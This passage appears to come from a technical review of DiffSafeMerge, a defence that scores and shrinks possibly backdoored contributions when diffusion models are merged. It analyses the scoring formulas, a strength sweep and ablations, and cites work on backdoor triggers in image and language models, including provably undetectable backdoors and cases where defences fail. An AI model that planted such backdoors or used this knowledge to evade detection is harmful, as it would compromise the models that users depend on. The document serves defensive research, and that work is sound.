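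Ĥ = clip((H − median) / MAD, 0, 5) / 5

where "clip" cuts off values below 0 and above 5. A product at or below the median becomes 0, and one at least five MADs above it becomes 1. The defender then averages each block's two highest family scores to get H̄. A block does not have to react to all four families, but a strong reaction to only one of them can bring it no higher than 0.5.

The next step protects useful blocks. For each removal, the defender checks how much the denoising loss on clean images rises, counts any fall as zero, and averages over all the tests. The same median scaling turns this average cost into a number Û between 0 and 1, which discounts the score:

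r = H̄ × (1 − Û)

A block's score is not discounted if removing the block harms clean denoising no more than the median removal does. If the harm is at least five MADs above the median, the score is zero, however strongly the block reacts. Because the discount is calculated for the whole block, it protects a backdoor in a block that clean denoising needs as much as the useful weights around it.

Finally, percentile scaling spreads the discounted scores over the range from 0 to 1:

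b = clip((r − p50) / (p90 − p50), 0, 1)

Here p50 and p90 are the median and 90th percentile of r over all source–block pairs. The result, b, is the block's own risk before any adjustment for its source.

To see how the steps combine, suppose three blocks from one source each have a mean squared residual of 0.04 and a mean squared clean response of 0.02 (all numbers here are invented). The median product over all pairs is 0.28, the MAD is 0.15, and the two highest probe families give the same result. The p50 is 0.10 and the p90 is 0.50.

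| Step | Steady block | Erratic block | Useful block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amplification, log(1 + 0.04/0.02) | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Stability (cosine) | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Product | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.88 |
| After median scaling | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Scaled cost of removal | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.90 |
| After the discount | 0.60 | 0 | 0.08 |
| After percentile scaling | 1 | 0 | 0 |

All three blocks react equally strongly. The erratic block gets a risk of 0 because its residual changes direction, and the useful block gets 0 because the model needs it for clean images. Only the steady block, which the model can do without, gets the maximum risk.

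### A minimum risk for a whole source

Ranking every block of every source on one scale can miss a compromised source. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one source's ten blocks have discounted scores between 0.50 and 1.00, and another's ten have scores between 0 and 0.48. The median of all 20 lies between 0.48 and 0.50, so percentile scaling gives every block of the lower-scoring source a risk of 0. All ten blocks would then enter the merge at full strength, even if that source had its own backdoor.

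Zhang and colleagues therefore add a minimum risk, or floor, for each source. They take s_i, the highest discounted score of any block in source i, and compare it with s_max, the highest in the whole merge:

p_i = s_i / s_max if s_i ≥ 0.45 · s_max, otherwise 0

a = max(b, 0.70 · p_i)

A block's final risk, a, is the larger of its own score and its source's floor. The highest-scoring source always has p = 1 and so a floor of 0.70. In the example of 20 blocks, the lower-scoring source has p = 0.48 and a floor of about 0.34, so the defence would shrink all of its blocks somewhat.

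The floor has an abrupt cutoff. A source whose best block reaches 45% of the top score gets a floor of 0.315, while one whose best block reaches 44% gets no floor. This could matter when a clean source has the top score and the compromised one falls just short of the cutoff.

The floor also overrides much of the detail in the top-scoring source's block scores. If the three blocks in the table belong to that source, the erratic and useful blocks both go from 0 to 0.70, and the discount no longer protects the useful one. Every block in the source ends up with a risk between 0.70 and 1. The block scores still affect how much the defence removes from one block relative to another, but the decision to cut most of the source depends on its single highest-scoring block.

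### What happens when every source is clean

Many merges may contain no backdoor, but some block will still come top because R3S ranks the sources' blocks against each other. This follows from the formulas and is not an experimental finding by Zhang and colleagues.

Percentile scaling gives about a tenth of the source–block pairs the maximum risk, because every score at or above the 90th percentile becomes 1. With 20 pairs, two get the maximum, whether their blocks have a backdoor or are just slightly more sensitive than the rest. The only exception is when the median and the 90th percentile are practically equal, in which case every pair gets 0.

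The source floor works in the same way. Zhang and colleagues remove the floor when the top score is below 0.000001, which they treat as negligible evidence. But the defender applies this safeguard after median scaling, which has already removed the absolute size of the reactions. If every product H in a merge were a thousand times smaller, the median and the MAD would shrink by the same factor, so the scaled scores would stay the same and the top-scoring source would still get its floor of 0.70. The safeguard takes effect only in unusual cases, such as when no block has a residual that agrees between any two ratios, or when every suspicious block gets the full discount.

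R3S can therefore identify the most suspicious source in a merge, but it can't show that no source is suspicious. A risk of 0.70 does not mean a 70% chance of a backdoor, and Zhang and colleagues say that p is not a probability. A later check on clean denoising loss can reduce the cuts if they do too much damage. In the one merge of two clean models that Zhang and colleagues tested, image quality hardly changed, although the reference alone did about as well.

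An absolute scale would need examples of what clean models do. In *Elijah*, An and colleagues get one by measuring features of models known to be clean and choosing a threshold that would wrongly flag a small share of them, such as 5%. A merging service could similarly compute the unscaled products for merges of clean sources and see how high they usually go. But it would need several clean models of the same architecture, and DiffSafeMerge assumes only one, the reference.

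### Why a generic probe might set off an unknown backdoor

The scoring depends on the backdoored blocks reacting to the probes. None of the four probe families is the trigger, so we need a reason to expect a dormant backdoor to respond to them.

A fixed probe may activate a backdoor without matching its trigger, because training rarely ties a backdoor to a single exact input. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) found that patterns unlike the original trigger can activate the same backdoor in an image classifier, because the network gives many different inputs nearly the same internal representation. However, they found those patterns by deliberate search, which shows only that such inputs exist, and four fixed patterns might not include one.

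The best evidence for undirected probes comes from Erichson, Taylor and Mahoney (2020), in *Noise-Response Analysis of Deep Neural Networks Quantifies Robustness and Fingerprints Structural Malware*. They fed image classifiers images of random noise and counted how often each network assigned one to some class with more than 95% confidence. A clean CIFAR-10 classifier did so for 18.9% of the images, while five versions with backdoors triggered by a small square patch did so for between 93.6% and 99.9%. The backdoored networks tended to assign the noise to the target class, even though it did not contain the patch. The test took less than two seconds per model and needed no data.

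The effect varied in strength. On CIFAR-100, one backdoored network classified only 43.6% of the noise images with high confidence, compared with 0.3% for its clean counterpart. The same type of network reached 99.9% with other target classes. Erichson and colleagues also chose the noise level for each comparison after seeing where clean and backdoored networks differed most, which a defender with an unknown model can't do. They tested simple triggers, mainly patches and watermarks.

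Their results also suggest that the R3S probes may be too weak. They found that under weak noise, a network's class scores rose and fell in proportion to the noise and did not drift toward the target on average. The sink appeared only with stronger noise. For the CIFAR-10 classifier just described, the noise had a standard deviation of 10, on a scale where the trigger had a strength between 0.5 and 2. R3S changes a diffusion model's input noise by only a tenth of its size. Classifiers and diffusion models cannot be compared directly, because noise is a diffusion model's normal input, but a reaction to strong noise does not show that a weak probe will cause one.

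*BAN* (2024) reports that backdoored classifiers similarly shift toward the target class as noise grows, but this defence applies the noise to neurons inside the network and optimises it.

Findings on how exact a trigger has to be in language models are mixed. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), which aims to find backdoors without assuming anything about the trigger, reports that partial or corrupted versions of a trigger can still activate the backdoor at high rates, and treats this as one sign of a backdoor. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that alternative trigger words also produced harmful answers, and that the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference. However, *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024) found that the attack success rate fell sharply when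 the prompt contained only one word of a three-word trigger. It also notes that partial triggers work quite well on image networks, which is more encouraging for R3S. Even so, a fragment of the trigger is much closer to the full trigger than a patch or texture chosen without any knowledge of it.

Altered noise is at least the right kind of input for probing diffusion models. *DisDet* (2024) reports that, in earlier attacks on these models, starting noise containing a trigger differs measurably from ordinary random noise. A probe also makes the noise differ from ordinary random noise, so it resembles those triggers in that respect.

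A fixed probe may have very little in common with any particular trigger. In *Elijah*, An and colleagues treat the shift inside a backdoored diffusion model as proportional to the trigger pattern, and say that only the trigger activates it. A probe would then cause a reaction to the extent that it overlaps with the trigger. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so a random disturbance typically has only about 2% of its length in the direction of any given pattern (1/√3072 ≈ 0.018). A patch probe could overlap much more with a patch-shaped trigger in the same place, but hardly at all with one in another corner. *Elijah* avoids this problem by adjusting a candidate pattern until it produces the expected shift. An and colleagues reported close to 100% detection accuracy on 151 clean and 296 backdoored models, but *DiffSafeMerge* rules out this kind of search as too slow.

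The most direct test of R3S would be to score merges of one clean and one backdoored source and count how often the backdoored one gets the higher risk score. Zhang and colleagues made such merges but do not report this count. Their only published detailed breakdown of scores comes from a merge in which both sources had backdoors. The highest risks were in the same three blocks of both sources: the middle block and two labelled D3 and D4. These blocks may contain the backdoors, or they may react most to disturbances in any network of this design. The same breakdown for a merge of clean sources would help distinguish these explanations. Zhang and colleagues caution that the breakdown explains how the score is made up and does not locate the cause of the backdoor. The defence's success in removing backdoors doesn't show which explanation is right either, since cutting randomly chosen blocks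 also stopped the attack in the merge where they tried it.

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a classifier can contain a backdoor such that nobody without a secret key can feasibly find even one input that reveals it. Their proof concerns classifiers built to hide such a backdoor, and the backdoors in the DiffSafeMerge tests are much cruder. But it means no fixed set of probes can guarantee a reaction from every backdoor, so a low R3S score does not prove that a source is safe.

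## Shrinking suspicious contributions toward the reference

DiffSafeMerge lowers a source's coefficient in each block based on that source's risk there. Any risk above zero can reduce the source's share, and the reference's weights make up the difference.

### From a risk to a coefficient

If a source has an intended coefficient α and its contribution to a block has risk a, Zhang and colleagues set the new coefficient to

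c = α(1 − ηa)

The strength, η, is a single number between 0 and 1 that applies to the whole merge. At η = 0, every coefficient keeps its intended value. At η = 1, a contribution with a risk of 1 disappears and one with a risk of 0.35 loses 35% of its coefficient. Changing η scales all the cuts by the same factor, so it doesn't affect which contributions lose the most.

Take a half-and-half merge and a block with a risk of 1 in the first source and 0.35 in the second. At full strength, the coefficients are

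0.5 × (1 − 1) = 0 and 0.5 × (1 − 0.35) = 0.325

They used to add up to 1 and now add up to 0.325. Writing out the task vectors shows where the other 0.675 went:

θ0 + Σ ci(θi − θ0) = (1 − Σ ci)θ0 + Σ ciθi

The reference's share of the block is one minus the sum of the sources' coefficients, here 67.5%. The weight in the earlier example, which was 1.0 in the reference and 0.8 in the second source, falls from 1.1 in the intended merge to 0.675 × 1.0 + 0.325 × 0.8 = 0.935.

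The top-scoring source normally has a risk of at least 0.70 in every block, so at full strength its coefficient in a half-and-half merge is at most 0.15. The source stays in the merge, as the service's rule requires, but the result is close to leaving it out.

### The bound on change within a block

Zhang and colleagues limit how far each block can move from the intended merge. They add up the changes to the coefficients:

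D = Σ |ci − αi|

If D exceeds 0.85, the defence multiplies every cut in the block by 0.85/D, which brings the total down to 0.85. Otherwise, it leaves the coefficients unchanged.

In the example above, D is 0.5 + 0.175 = 0.675, so the bound changes nothing. If both sources had a risk of 1, the formula would set both coefficients to 0 and D would be 1. The bound would then reduce each cut from 0.5 to 0.425, leaving each source with 0.075 and the reference with 0.85.

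The defence only lowers coefficients, so D always equals the reference's share of a block, and the bound limits that share to 85%. D can't exceed η, so the bound has no effect at strengths of 0.75 or below. Even at full strength, it applies to a half-and-half merge only when the two risks add up to more than 1.7.

The bound doesn't prevent any particular source from being removed. Removing one source completely from a half-and-half block changes the total by only 0.5, which is well within the limit. When the bound applies, it partly restores every source that was cut, including the most suspicious one. With risks of 1 and 0.9, for example, the first source would end up with a coefficient of about 0.05 and the second with about 0.10.

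It also limits the coefficients, not the weights. Cutting a coefficient by 0.5 moves the network much further if the source's fine-tuning changed the block a lot. Zhang and colleagues chose 0.85 by tuning on two merges and didn't derive it from any measure of safety or quality.

### Why the coefficients are not rescaled

Many merging tools would divide the new coefficients by their sum so they add up to 1 again. In the first example, 0 would stay at 0 and 0.325 would become 1. The block would then be an exact copy of the second source, giving that source twice the share the user intended.

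If the second source were the compromised one, rescaling would give its backdoor more influence than it would have had with no defence. The scores can be wrong, and the defence had already rated this source as somewhat suspicious, with a risk of 0.35.

Rescaling can also undo the defence completely. If both sources have a risk of 1, their bounded coefficients are both 0.075, and dividing each by their sum gives 0.5, which restores the intended merge. This happens whenever the defence cuts every source by the same proportion. It is a serious problem when several sources have backdoors in the same block, because their risks there may well be similar. In one test merge with two backdoored sources, the attack still worked every time after rescaling.

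Without rescaling, no source's coefficient can rise above its intended value. The attack success rate may still rise, because networks are not linear and a clean source may have been interfering with the backdoor. Suppose the first source in the example is clean and the second is compromised. The backdoor's coefficient falls from 0.5 to 0.325, but the clean source that was interfering with it no longer contributes to the block.

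Anyone building this defence on an existing merging tool has to check whether it rescales the coefficients to sum to 1 by default. The documentation for Arcee AI's *mergekit* lists rescaling as the default for linear merging, and the settings template in the *weighted averaging* guide for FusionBench, another merging toolkit, also turns it on. This default makes sense for a plain average of complete models. Without it, a merge with coefficients of 0 and 0.325 and no reference would shrink every weight to about a third of its proper size. A simple fix for the defence is to include the reference as another model with a coefficient of 0.675, which brings the total to 1, so rescaling doesn't change the coefficients.

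### Choosing a strength with clean images

The defender still has to choose η. A higher value removes more of any backdoor detected using the scores, but also more of what the sources learned. Without the trigger, the defender can't measure how much of a backdoor has been removed, so Zhang and colleagues choose η based on how much of the sources' learning is lost.

They build five versions of the merged model, with strengths of 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0, and measure the denoising loss of each on the small set of clean images. The defence then returns the strongest version that satisfies

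loss of the candidate ≤ 1.02 × loss of the intended merge

The table continues the example, with invented losses. The limit is 1.02 × 0.0300 = 0.0306.

| Strength η | First source | Second source | Reference | Clean loss | Within budget? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.325 | 0.675 | 0.0309 | No |
| 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.369 | 0.506 | 0.0305 | Yes |
| 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.413 | 0.338 | 0.0303 | Yes |
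| 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.456 | 0.169 | 0.0301 | Yes |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.0300 | Yes |

The defence would choose a strength of 0.75, so the first source would keep a quarter of its intended coefficient in this block, even though its risk there was the highest possible. A real merge has many blocks but uses a single strength for all of them, so damage in one block can weaken the cuts in every block.

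Because the defence takes the strongest version that passes, it cuts as much as the budget permits, whether or not there is a backdoor. If the reference denoises the clean images about as well as the intended merge does, full strength is likely to pass, and two clean sources could lose much of their influence.

### What the loss limit guarantees

The selection step guarantees that the defended model's average measured loss on those eight images is at most 2% above that of the intended merge. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so at least two are missing from the check. The defence also uses the same images to calculate the risks, so they aren't an independent test of the result.

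The limit is relative to the intended merge, so it is easier to meet when that merge is poor. Some of the undefended merges in the DiffSafeMerge tests produced very poor images without a trigger, and a defended model could do just as badly and still pass.

The check does not measure whether the backdoor is gone, because a dormant backdoor barely affects results on clean images. The intended merge always passes because it is compared with itself. If the other four versions all fail, the service returns the intended merge with any backdoor at full strength. A partial reduction may not help much either. In one test merge, halving the backdoor's strength left the attack fully effective.

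*From Parameters to Feature Space* argues that editing weights directly has trouble removing backdoors without harming clean performance, because the weights responsible for each are hard to separate. An attacker who deliberately put the backdoor in weights that clean denoising needs could make strong cuts exceed the loss limit, so the defence would settle for weaker ones. Zhang and colleagues tested an attacker who knew the defence, but that attack optimised against the risk score, not the loss limit.

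A small change in loss doesn't guarantee good images either. In *Optimizers for Diffusion Models*, Bolatov, Shulgin and colleagues (2026) trained diffusion models on small images of celebrity faces with seven optimisers, which are rules for updating a network's weights during training. The denoising losses differed by only 1.8% from best to worst, but FID ranged from 6.3 to 15.3, and the optimiser with the third-lowest loss had the worst FID. A 2% loss budget therefore couldn't have separated the best model from the worst. These models were trained separately, and merges of closely related sources may behave more predictably.

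*When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026) comes closer to the merging case because it adds random errors to a trained model's predictions. FID changed sharply and erratically as the errors grew. *Making Reconstruction FID Predictive of Diffusion Generation FID* (2026) also found that diffusion loss was an unreliable guide to image quality, but it compared models that work with different compressed versions of images. That is further from the defender's case, where all five candidates have the same architecture and make predictions about the same images.

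One reason for the mismatch is that the loss averages over denoising steps that don't matter equally. *Diagnosing and Improving Diffusion Models by Estimating the Optimal Loss Value* (2025) found that errors at high noise levels led to poor images in models that predict noise, the type DiffSafeMerge uses. These errors add little to the average because noise is easiest to predict when the input is almost all noise.

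Suppose the losses at three steps, from least to most noise, are 0.060, 0.020 and 0.010. Their mean is 0.030, and a 2% budget allows the three to rise by a total of 0.0018. If the whole increase came at the noisiest step, the loss there would rise by 18% and the model would still pass. The budget could therefore miss damage at the steps where damage does the most harm. A separate limit for each step would catch this example, but it would still not measure the quality of the finished images. In one of the face merges, FID was much worse after the defence than before it.

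### What the reference has to provide

The method requires the reference to be free of backdoors, to be the real ancestor of every source, and to work well enough to replace the parts that the defence removes.

DiffSafeMerge could not normally find or remove a backdoor in the reference, because it scores and shrinks only task vectors. The sources would normally inherit the backdoor, so subtracting the reference from each source would cancel it out of the task vectors. If fine-tuning had happened to weaken the backdoor in one source, that source's task vector would include the correction, and shrinking it would help restore the backdoor.

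*Fine-mixing* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2022), an earlier defence for single language models, makes the same assumption. It treats the original BERT weights as clean because users can download them from trusted sources such as Google and Microsoft. This is reasonable for a well-known model from its official page, but less so when the common ancestor is itself a community fine-tune.

The reference must also be a real ancestor because mixing weights only works reliably between related models. In *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021) averaged the weights of CLIP with those of versions fine-tuned on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Accuracy stayed high all the way between the original and fine-tuned weights. They attribute this to the models' shared training history, and note that mixing all the layers of networks that lack a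 shared history typically gives a model no better than an untrained network.

Moving toward a good reference can also improve accuracy. In the same tests, the averaged models were 1.6 percentage points more accurate on ImageNet than ordinary fine-tuned ones, and they beat earlier methods by 4 to 6 points on altered collections such as sketches. A coefficient of 0.5 was close to the best across a range of experiments. But the averages used the same coefficient in every layer, and DiffSafeMerge can use a different one in each block, so these results don't show that its mixtures will work as well.

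*From Parameters to Feature Space* gives a mathematical reason why the distance between two models matters. Let u be the position on the line between them, from 0 to 1. If the network behaved linearly, its internal features at u would be the same mixture of the two models' features. The actual features differ from that mixture by at most

u(1 − u) · λ · ‖δ‖² / 2

where ‖δ‖ is the distance between the two sets of weights and λ is a limit on how sharply the features curve along the way. Doubling the distance makes this limit four times as large. A reference that differs from a source only by light fine-tuning should therefore mix with it fairly predictably. For an unrelated model, the limit would be too loose to promise anything.

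### When the sources have skills that the reference lacks

Within a block, the defence multiplies a source's whole task vector by one number, c. If the task vector contains a useful skill s and a backdoor b, the result is c(s + b), so both shrink by the same proportion. The defence can separate them only when they are in different blocks or sources. Otherwise, it relies on the backdoor failing before the skill does, or on the reference or another source having the same skill.

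*Fine-mixing* uses the original BERT as its reference, even though that model has not learned to classify reviews as positive or negative. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues started with backdoored versions of BERT that had learned this skill, reset a random selection of their weights to the original values, and then fine-tuned the result on 64 clean examples. They also reset the representations of the 200 most suspicious-looking words. On a collection of film reviews, the ASR fell from 100% to an average of 16.6% over seven attacks, while accuracy fell from 91.7% to 89.5%.

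The backdoored models were still worth using, because training BERT on the 64 examples alone gave an accuracy of only 76.1%. Fine-tuning a backdoored model without first resetting any weights left the ASR at 100%. The reset weakened the backdoor enough for fine-tuning to work, and the fine-tuning helped restore the skill. Resetting more weights generally removed more of the backdoor but also reduced accuracy more.

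DiffSafeMerge has no retraining step, so a skill it removes stays lost unless the reference or another source can supply it. In the six-task CLIP merge described earlier, reverting completely to the reference would lower average accuracy by about 17 points, and by more on tasks that CLIP does badly without fine-tuning.

The DiffSafeMerge tests can't measure well how much shrinking toward the reference erases what the sources learned, because the reference alone did about as well as a merge of two clean sources. Its FID was 50.9, against 50.4 for the plain average and 51.2 for the defended model. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that using only the reference throws away what the sources learned.

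The loss budget protects a special skill only if the clean images require it. Suppose one source has learned to draw faces with glasses, which the reference draws badly, and none of the clean images shows glasses. The defence could remove the skill without increasing the measured loss. Even if one of eight images showed glasses, its loss could rise by 16% while the average rose by only 2%, assuming that all eight started with the same loss and the other seven losses didn't change.

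A service could choose clean images for each source's speciality and apply the 2% limit to each group separately. It would need to know what each source was for and have suitable images, whereas Zhang and colleagues assume only a handful of general clean images.

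## How well scoring and shrinking worked in tests

Zhang and colleagues tested DiffSafeMerge on merges of two unconditional diffusion models, each with an intended coefficient of 0.5. The source models generated either CIFAR-10 images or CelebA-HQ faces. Three of the four attacks, BadDiffusion, VillanDiffusion and UIBDiffusion, target single diffusion models. The fourth, BadMerging, targets merges, and they applied it to diffusion models instead of CLIP classifiers.

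For each attack and dataset, one merge combined a clean source with a source whose target was a picture of a hat, and another combined a hat source with one whose target was a cat. No UIBDiffusion models were available for faces, so there were 14 merges. Seven had one target and seven had two, making 21 combinations of merge and target. Zhang and colleagues ran each combination with three random seeds, generating 1,024 triggered images per seed for CIFAR-10 and 256 for faces.

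The defended models produced no target picture in any of these runs, totaling 43,776 triggered images. But in 10 of the 14 cases, the intended merge didn't produce one either, because averaging two sources had already diluted the backdoor enough.

The hat backdoors themselves worked. When Zhang and colleagues combined the predictions of the two backdoored CIFAR-10 sources instead of their weights, the hat appeared in 93% to 100% of triggered images for all four attacks. Averaging the weights reduced this to almost zero for every attack except BadMerging. Ordinary retraining has less effect on a single model. An and colleagues fine-tuned a BadDiffusion model on a tenth of the clean training data, and its ASR stayed close to 100%.

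The results for the cat backdoors are more doubtful. On CIFAR-10, the cat never appeared under any merging method or defence tested, so those four combinations provide little evidence of whether a defence works.

### The four merges in which the hat survived

The table shows the four merges where the intended merge still produced the hat, using the first seed.

| Merge | ASR, intended | ASR, defended | FID, intended | FID, defended |
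|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadMerging, CIFAR-10, one backdoored source | 100% | 0% | 429.4 | 50.1 |
| BadMerging, CIFAR-10, two backdoored sources | 100% | 0% | 434.3 | 59.8 |
| VillanDiffusion, CIFAR-10, two backdoored sources | 0.2% | 0% | 48.9 | 46.9 |
| BadMerging, CelebA-HQ, two backdoored sources | 48% | 0% | 141.4 | 141.7 |

The 0.2% for VillanDiffusion is two images out of 1,024, so the evidence that DiffSafeMerge removes a working backdoor comes from only three merges. All three used the same attack, and Zhang and colleagues had used at least one of them (the second row) to tune the defence.

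The two CIFAR-10 merges with BadMerging are also odd examples of a hidden backdoor. Zhang and colleagues measure FID on images made without a trigger, and a merge of two clean CIFAR-10 models scores about 50. At an FID of 430, the untriggered images must be so bad that a user would notice something was wrong even without knowing about backdoors. The merged model may draw hats whether or not the trigger is present, which would explain both the 100% ASR and the high FID. Counting the hats in the untriggered images would show whether it does.

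The result for the face merge is more convincing. About half of the triggered images matched the hat before the defence and none did afterwards, while the FID hardly changed. But this is only one merge, and its ordinary images weren't good before or after the defence.

### What a triggered input produces after the defence

An ASR of zero means only that no image came close enough to the target to count as a match. The model may still treat triggered inputs differently from others. In all 24 CIFAR-10 runs with the hat as target, the mean squared difference between the defended model's triggered images and the hat was 0.2406, to four decimal places. The triggered inputs probably produced much the same featureless image each time, because varied pictures of animals and vehicles would be unlikely to give the same figure for every attack and seed.

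A clean model might also produce a blank picture when the trigger is present. An and colleagues note that clean diffusion models usually generate poor images when a pattern is added to the starting noise, because their training never included such a shift. A blank picture is therefore compatible with successful removal of the backdoor, and it is better than a picture the attacker chose.

The same measurements show traces of backdoors that don't appear in the ASR. In the VillanDiffusion merge on CIFAR-10, the average difference from the hat was 0.1753 before the defence, well above the 0.05 threshold for a match. The defence raised it to 0.2406, removing the remaining resemblance. The defence was less thorough in the VillanDiffusion merge of two backdoored face models, where the structural similarity to the hat (1 for identical images) fell only from 0.20 to 0.13. This merge never counted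 as producing the hat, before or after the defence. In the other defended face merges, the similarity was below 0.001.

### The cost when there is nothing to remove

The 10 merges that were already safe show how the defence affects image quality when there is no attack to stop. Five of them were on CIFAR-10, and FID rose in all five, by 0.1 to 3.4 points with the first seed.

The five face merges varied much more:

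| Face merge | FID, intended | FID, defended |
|---|---|---|
| BadMerging, one backdoored source | 165.7 | 187.9 |
| BadDiffusion, one backdoored source | 93.2 | 63.8 |
| BadDiffusion, two backdoored sources | 82.2 | 77.6 |
| VillanDiffusion, one backdoored source | 248.4 | 339.8 |
| VillanDiffusion, two backdoored sources | 186.0 | 186.6 |

The rise from 248 to 340 was consistent across seeds, with the other two giving 338 and 342. The model must also have stayed within the 2% limit on clean denoising loss, which makes this the clearest case in the tests of a small change in loss accompanying a large change in the finished images. A user with this merge would have been better off without the defence because the backdoor was already harmless, but they could not have known that.

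The merge of two clean CIFAR-10 models went better, with almost no change in FID and no invalid outputs. Together with the five safe CIFAR-10 merges, this suggests that an unnecessary defence does little harm when the reference already generates the same kind of image well. Zhang and colleagues did not test a merge of two clean face models, which the results above give more reason to worry about.

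### Raising the strength

Zhang and colleagues examined the CIFAR-10 merge with two BadMerging sources in much more detail than the other merges. This merge was one of those used for tuning, and all the results from here to the end of the ablations come from it. They first varied the strength η, which scales all the cuts together. The results of this test cover all three seeds.

| Strength η | ASR | FID |
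|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 435.41 |
| 0.25 | 100% | 407.17 |
| 0.5 | 100% | 252.97 |
| 0.75 | 0.749% | 93.05 |
| 1 | 0% | 57.11 |

The backdoor stopped working abruptly as the shrinking got stronger. At half strength, the triggered images still matched the hat every time, but at three-quarters strength only 23 of 3,072 did. Somewhere between the two, the sources' contributions became too small for the backdoor to work. A defender who chose half strength to protect image quality would have gained no protection from the backdoor.

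The FID improves at every step, without the expected trade-off between removing the backdoor and keeping image quality. The intended merge generates very poor images and the reference alone generates good ones (FID 52.35), so moving from the merge toward the reference improves quality while weakening the backdoor.

The loss check therefore involved no trade-off in this merge, and it allowed shrinking at full strength. The sweep shows that strong shrinkage can stop this attack. It doesn't show what strength DiffSafeMerge would set when the sources draw something well that the reference draws badly, which is the case the check is meant to handle.

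### Does it matter which blocks shrink?

The sweep leaves open whether the risk scores contributed anything. Perhaps any large move toward the reference would have worked. Zhang and colleagues ran three controls on the same merge to find out:

| Method | ASR | FID |
|---|---|---|
| DiffSafeMerge | 0% | 57.11 |
| The reference alone | 0% | 52.35 |
| All contributions shrunk equally | 0% | 51.73 |
| Randomly chosen blocks shrunk | 0% | 56.04, 82.00 and 94.60 |

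All three controls stopped the attack. The random control has three FIDs because Zhang and colleagues drew the blocks three times. Shrinking everything equally needs no probes or scores, and its FID was about five points better than the full method's.

A gap of five points is too small to show that equal shrinkage is better, because the full method's own FID ranged from 54.7 to 59.8 over the three seeds. The usual FID estimate is also biased when it comes from a finite sample, and each seed here used only 1,024 images. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance*, describe 50,000 as the standard number. Using the same number of images for every model doesn't solve this, because the bias differs between models and one can score a few points better just because its bias is smaller. Chong and Forsyth (2019), in *Effectively Unbiased FID and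 Inception Score and where to find them*, trained two image generators with the same architecture and found that which one had the better FID depended on how many images they used. This bias can't plausibly explain a fall in FID from 435 to 57.

The controls show that the scores were not necessary for removing the backdoor in this merge, and there is no sign that they preserved quality better than equal shrinkage did. The scores may have helped compared with an unlucky choice of blocks, since two of the three random draws had FIDs of 82 and 95. But a user can also avoid that risk by shrinking all blocks equally.

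Zhang and colleagues concede much of this. They write that the random controls support only a claim about unstable quality, and do not show that their score is necessary or the only way to reach an ASR of zero. They also call their component test results specific to this case. They object that using the reference alone loses what the sources learned, but this objection is weaker against equal shrinkage, which keeps part of every source.

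The choice of merge also made it hard to show that the scores help. Both sources had backdoors, so cutting both heavily was right. Both also generated the same kind of picture as the reference. Scoring should matter most when a clean source with a rare skill is merged with a compromised one. Equal shrinkage would then weaken both the skill and the backdoor, whereas shrinking by a good score would mainly cut the compromised source. Zhang and colleagues had merges with one clean and one backdoored source, but they ran these controls only on the merge with two backdoors. For a fair test, the one-backdoor merges would also need sources with different skills.

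Equal shrinkage does require the user to choose how much to shrink, and the sweep shows that too little achieves nothing. The user could also apply DiffSafeMerge's loss check to equal shrinkage to choose the amount. In this merge, the check would probably have allowed heavy shrinkage, because quality improves as the sources' shares fall.

### Removing one component at a time

Zhang and colleagues also removed or changed individual parts of the defence. The table gives all 12 variants.

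| Variant | ASR | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Full method (8 clean images, four probe families) | 0% | 57.11 |
| No minimum risk for each source | 97.95% | 406.70 |
| Coefficients rescaled to sum to 1 | 100% | 438.31 |
| Mask and texture probes only | 100% | 268.00 |
| 16 clean images | 100% | 130.88 |
| No "output-time evidence" in the score | 4.66% | 68.46 |
| No stability term | 0% | 49.67 |
| No discount for useful blocks | 0% | 48.51 |
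| No check on clean loss | 0% | 56.48 |
| No bound on change within a block | 0% | 55.21 |
| Shrinkage by source only | 0% | 58.53 |
| Noise and patch probes only | 0% | 51.62 |
| 4 clean images | 0% | 47.88 |

The method failed without the minimum risk, or floor. Zhang and colleagues report this as a sensitivity of this merge, but the formulas suggest a reason. Without the floor, percentile scaling leaves at least half of the contributions at their full coefficients, whereas the floor cuts the top-scoring source heavily in every block. Cutting a whole source was enough by itself, unlike picking out individual blocks. Shrinkage by source only fits this reading, since it did about as well as the full method without using the differences between blocks.

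Rescaling fully restored the backdoor. The FID of 438 is almost the same as the intended merge's 435, which suggests that the defence had cut both sources by similar proportions.

The failure with 16 clean images is harder to explain, because the defence worked with four and eight, and more data should give a steadier estimate of how each block behaves. The extra images may have lowered one source's score below the cutoff for the floor, or the loss check may have selected a weaker strength. Either way, the defence probably cut too little, since the resulting FID of 131 lies between those at strengths of 0.5 and 0.75. The risks and the chosen strength for that run would show which explanation is right.

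This matters a lot in practice because the defender would not notice. Collecting 16 images instead of eight looks harmless or even careful. The merged model's ordinary images would be much better than those from the intended merge, and without the trigger there would be no sign that the attack still worked every time.

The defense also depends on the choice of probes. Noise and patch probes were sufficient, while mask and texture probes failed completely. Using all four families gives some protection against a poor choice, because the score uses only the two strongest reactions. But all four might miss a different trigger, and these results don't show how common such triggers are.

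Several other components made no difference to the ASR, and removing two of them, the stability term and the discount that protects useful blocks, improved the FID by between seven and nine points. The result for the discount is surprising. It may again come from the state of the undefended merge, because sparing parts of a merge that already works badly may not help the finished images. The discount might be useful in a merge that produces good ordinary images. Removing the loss check changed the FID by only 0.6, unsurprisingly, since the check had already accepted full strength.

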